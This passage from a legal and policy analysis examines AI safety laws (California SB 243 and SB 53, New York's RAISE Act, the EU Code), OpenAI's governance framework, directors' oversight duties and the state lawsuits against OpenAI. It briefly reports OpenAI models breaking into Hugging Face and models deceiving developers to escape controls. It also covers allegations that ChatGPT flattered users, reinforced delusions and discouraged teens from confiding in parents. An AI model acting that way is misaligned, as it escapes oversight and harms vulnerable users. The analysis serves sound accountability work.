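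From 1 July 2027, operators must report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will post data from the reports online. According to the law firm Epstein Becker Green, each report must include the number of crisis referrals in the previous calendar year and the operator's protocols for responding to suicidal thoughts. The number of referrals will be hard to interpret. ChatGPT would report about 62 million a year if it gave one referral a week to each of the 1.2 million users who, by OpenAI's 2025 estimate, show signs of suicidal planning. That total would leave out users who needed a referral and didn't get one, which is the failure the Youth AI Safety Institute found in its tests.

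An outside auditor could have looked for such failures. An earlier version of the bill required third-party audits, but legislators replaced them with self-reporting, and the bill lost some supporters as a result, according to a California Legislature analysis.

People who suffer an injury because an operator broke the law can sue for damages and a court order. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that they can also recover attorney's fees. This makes it easier to find a lawyer for a small claim. If a company has a sensible protocol that its chatbot often fails to follow, a court would have to decide whether the company "maintains" a protocol in the sense the law requires.

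It is also uncertain whether ChatGPT counts as a companion chatbot. Another analysis by the California Legislature contrasted general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Gemini with products like Replika, which are marketed as companions. But the law defines companion chatbots by what they can do. It covers systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. ChatGPT remembers earlier conversations, and some users have treated it as a friend.

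New York's AI companion law sets a broader standard. The New York Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) requires a companion to have a protocol for making "reasonable efforts" to detect and address users' suicidal thoughts, including a referral to crisis services. Under that wording, a court can judge how good the efforts were. Users can't bring that case themselves because enforcement falls to the attorney general, as Mitrani explains in *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*.

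Both laws require a referral to crisis services, which OpenAI had been training its models to give since early 2023. They don't settle the questions on which advisers and executives have disagreed, such as when to alert a teenager's parents or call the police.

### What a developer must publish about severe risks

California's SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on large frontier developers, companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had over $500 million in revenue in the previous year. They must write, implement and publish a safety framework that describes how they test for catastrophic risks, how they judge their safeguards before a release, and what internal governance ensures that staff follow these procedures.

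The law lets the company design that governance. A framework would comply whether it gave the chief executive the final decision or an outside panel a veto. But a company that breaks its own published framework now breaks the law, so a published promise to consult a committee before each release would become enforceable.

The attorney general can seek a civil penalty, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). The maximum of $1 million per violation is unlikely to deter OpenAI, which implicitly valued itself at about $500 billion in October 2025. A public finding that OpenAI broke its own safety rules might harm the company more.

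SB 53 also requires companies to report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Loss of control over a model counts by itself only if someone is physically hurt, and nobody appears to have been when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. A model that deceives its developer to escape the developer's controls can count without an injury, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

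Like SB 243, the law relies on what companies report about themselves. The law firm Steptoe notes that earlier California proposals would have required third-party audits and a "kill switch" for some systems.

New York's RAISE Act resembles California's SB 53, mostly because Governor Kathy Hochul wanted it to. She signed the original bill in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). On 27 March 2026, she signed amendments that brought it closer to California's law. Davis Polk explains that large developers must publish frameworks and follow them. They will also have 72 hours to report an incident.

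The main difference is who supervises. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) describes a new office in the Department of Financial Services with power to make rules. The office could use that power to demand more detail about how a company reaches its decisions. The attorney general will still bring any lawsuit for penalties, but a specialist regulator may read frameworks more closely than the attorney general's office, which must also enforce other consumer laws.

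The EU Code of Practice commits companies that sign it to assign responsibility for systemic risk, its term for severe, large-scale harm. They meet this commitment if a board committee or suitable independent body oversees the risk, senior executives manage it, another executive monitors that work, and someone provides assurance that the whole process is adequate. Signing is voluntary, but it is a convenient way to show compliance with the AI Act, which binds companies whether or not they sign.

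Under the Code, the executive who monitors a risk must not also run activities that create it, such as research and development. In July 2026 OpenAI placed its safety teams under an executive who also runs research, which would be hard to reconcile with the Code's model unless someone else does the monitoring. The possible fine is also much larger than under the American laws. A fine of 3% would be $600 million for a company with annual sales of $20 billion.

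### How OpenAI's framework answers these rules

OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to satisfy both SB 53 and the EU Code. The document makes two subsidiaries responsible for compliance, OpenAI OpCo in California and OpenAI Ireland in the EU. It gives OpenAI Ireland's board oversight of systemic risk "for EU purposes", but it doesn't name the executives who manage and monitor the risk. The public document is a summary of the framework that the Code requires, so the full version may name them.

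OpenAI Ireland's directors could in principle object to offering a model in Europe, but the company is a subsidiary, so its parent can presumably replace them.

OpenAI lets its Safety Advisory Group, several heads of department and its executives propose changes to the framework. The legal department runs the process and decides which updates are necessary. Material changes go to the Safety and Security Committee and the Irish board "for oversight", but the document doesn't require either body to approve them. The company publishes its reasons for these changes within 30 days. Until February 2026, Anthropic's rules required the board to approve changes to its safety policy.

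The text gives some support to Not For Private Gain's complaint that this framework is weaker than the Preparedness Framework. The Preparedness Framework sets out a path from the Safety Advisory Group to the chief executive and the board. Under the newer document, OpenAI justifies accepting a risk with recommendations from the group and outside experts "as available and appropriate". The document refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more on who approves a release. California could penalise OpenAI for bypassing that process if the reference makes the appendix part of the legal framework, but probably not if the appendix is only background.

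OpenAI instead says that the two documents together describe its practices, and that the Preparedness Framework also covers practices that go beyond the law. The newer document is broader in some respects, because it includes harmful manipulation and has a lower threshold for severe harm. However, OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and expects to handle much of that risk by monitoring models after release.

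The criticism points to a weakness in SB 53. Because a company can be fined for breaking a published promise, its lawyers have a reason to promise less. California could counter this by specifying more of what a framework must contain, though detailed rules might soon be outdated.

### The directors' duty of oversight

Individual directors of Delaware companies owe their company a duty of oversight, known as the Caremark duty after a 1996 case about a healthcare company whose payments to doctors had cost it about $250 million in fines and reimbursements. Shareholders bring claims for breach of this duty on the company's behalf.

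In Stone v. Ritter (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court set out two ways shareholders can hold directors liable for failing to oversee a company. They can prove that the directors made no real effort to set up a system for learning about serious problems, or that such a system existed and the directors consciously ignored it, for example by doing nothing about a clear warning. Either way, shareholders must show bad faith, which means the directors knew they were failing in their duty and were not merely careless.

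Few shareholders have won lawsuits claiming that directors failed to oversee their company. The judge in the original case, Caremark, called this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law". Before shareholders can demand testimony or most internal documents, they usually have to give specific facts showing that the board can't decide impartially whether to sue its own members. Delaware courts are also much readier to hold directors responsible for ignoring illegal conduct than for taking a bad business risk. Any damages normally go to the company, not to users who were harmed.

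Two cases about product safety got past these obstacles. In Marchand v. Barnhill (2019), shareholders sued the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The board had no food safety committee and did not regularly discuss food safety, and managers had not passed on alarming test results. In 2021, a court let a similar claim proceed against Boeing's directors over two crashes of the 737 MAX that killed 346 people, and the case settled for $237.5 million. Both courts treated safety as so central to the business that the board needed its own way of monitoring it.

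OpenAI's directors could answer a claim about severe risks by pointing to the Safety and Security Committee. A claim about suicidal users might be stronger, because it is unclear whether any board committee regularly reviews how ChatGPT responds to them. Shareholders would have to show what the directors were told. The new state laws could also help shareholders, since a chatbot company that ignores SB 243 is breaking the law, not just taking a commercial risk.

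A written warning from advisers would matter most if it reached the board. At a briefing, OpenAI's well-being council unanimously objected to erotic chat, and no account suggests that the directors heard of it. If the members had put the objection in writing and asked for it to go to the board, directors could not later say they were unaware of the danger. Shareholders can also ask to inspect board minutes and papers before suing. Delaware narrowed that right in 2025, mostly to formal records, so a letter in the board's papers would be much easier to find than a remark in a meeting with managers.

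Executives can be liable as well. In a 2023 case about sexual harassment at McDonald's, a Delaware court held that officers owe a duty of oversight within their own areas and must report serious warnings upwards. So an executive who in bad faith kept the council's objection from the board could face a claim even if the directors did not, provided the objection concerned a serious enough danger.

None of this obliges a board to follow advice. Directors who read a warning, ask questions and reject it for honest reasons probably won't be held liable, even if they are wrong. Discouraging written warnings to avoid liability is risky under the Blue Bell case, because directors who never hear about safety can be liable for having no system to monitor it.

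### The lawsuits by nine states

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) names five OpenAI entities, including the Foundation, and Altman personally. It brings ten claims, including deceptive marketing, gross negligence, defective design and creating a public nuisance. All of the claims except fraud also apply to Altman.

Florida's main allegation about a safety decision concerns GPT-4o, the model that Adam Raine and Jesse Van Rootselaar used. The state alleges that OpenAI moved the model's spring 2024 launch to the day before a Google release and cut months of safety testing to one week. It also alleges that when safety staff asked for more time, "Altman personally overruled them." The complaint quotes an employee as saying that the company planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe.

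Florida bases these allegations heavily on press reports. The employee's remark supports the claim that OpenAI rushed the testing, but Florida's complaint cites no document or witness to show Altman's own role. Florida will need better evidence at trial, because a chief executive is generally liable for a company's wrongs only if he took part in them. Altman's statement to Tucker Carlson that he can overrule the people who write ChatGPT's rules suggests he had control, but it doesn't prove he used it in spring 2024.

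Florida uses rejected advice as evidence of fault in its complaint against OpenAI. The state argues that the company could have built a safer product by listening to its own scientists, and that its leaders ignored their warnings. Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each violation if the defendants knew, or should have known, that it was unfair or deceptive, which a written warning would help to prove.

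In September, a judge sent the suit between OpenAI and Florida from federal court back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Fortune (2026) had reported in June that several other states were also investigating OpenAI and had sent it a subpoena about the safety of its users.

On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI in their own courts. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and to imitate compassion so that users would trust it, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged some people to harm themselves or others. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from confiding in their parents (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to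 adults*). News reports on the suits don't mention any executive as a defendant.

Most of the states' claims against OpenAI rest on general consumer protection law, so a state can bring them without having passed any rules about AI. A state can also treat a company's voluntary promises as deception if the company advertises its product as safe, or says it tests thoroughly, and knows otherwise. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes that 42 attorneys general took part in the 2023 litigation against Meta, and that all but one of the eight suing OpenAI are Republicans. A larger and more bipartisan group would put more pressure on OpenAI to settle.

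OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry, "not just one company." OpenAI also pointed to the outside experts who review its policies and its model's behaviour.

OpenAI could weaken its defense in court by citing expert review, because the states can then ask what the experts recommended and which recommendations it rejected. The clinicians' work on crisis responses would probably help the company, but the well-being council's view of erotic chat would be harder to present as support.

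### Whether the rules change who decides

SB 53's whistleblower protections may influence decisions more than the frameworks it requires companies to publish, because the protections affect what directors know. A frontier developer must not punish employees who work on critical safety risks for reporting a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to a superior. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and share the reports with officers and directors at least every quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, that person doesn't receive it.

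In 2023, OpenAI's independent directors depended on Sutskever and Murati for evidence about Altman. A channel like this would give directors another source. It would still be slow, since the warning signs before the Hugging Face breach appeared only about two months before the attack. It also wouldn't cover most disputes about crisis response, because SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, like the one in OpenAI's framework, requires a single incident with more than 50 victims or $1 billion in damage. The channel would probably not have covered the employees who wanted to report Van Rootselaar.

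The three safety employees OpenAI dismissed in October may have a similar difficulty. SB 53 protects reports to the government and inside the company, but not conversations with outside evaluators such as METR. Balesni says OpenAI objected to how much he talked to outside safety organisations. Other employment laws might still protect him.

The federal government could weaken or replace the state laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). In June 2026 OpenAI proposed writing SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois bill into federal law, a plan the Institute for Security and Technology has analysed. This would extend these duties to companies nationwide.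 But if Congress also barred states from going further, executives would keep most of the discretion the current laws leave them.

Some of the state lawsuits seek more than disclosure. Stan (2026) reports in *Stop calling it safe* that on 28 September Florida requested a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and to keep minors off ChatGPT. The order would also bind Altman, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some demands in the October suits would restrict work on self-improving models until OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values.

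An order like that would take part of the decision away from Altman and OpenAI's boards. A judge would have to choose who sets the guardrails and decide what counts as proof of alignment, which researchers disagree about. A state court may also hesitate to control research that a company does in California for users worldwide. A narrower order, such as one requiring OpenAI to verify ages or let an independent auditor test its crisis referrals, would be easier to supervise and would address the harm the states describe more directly.
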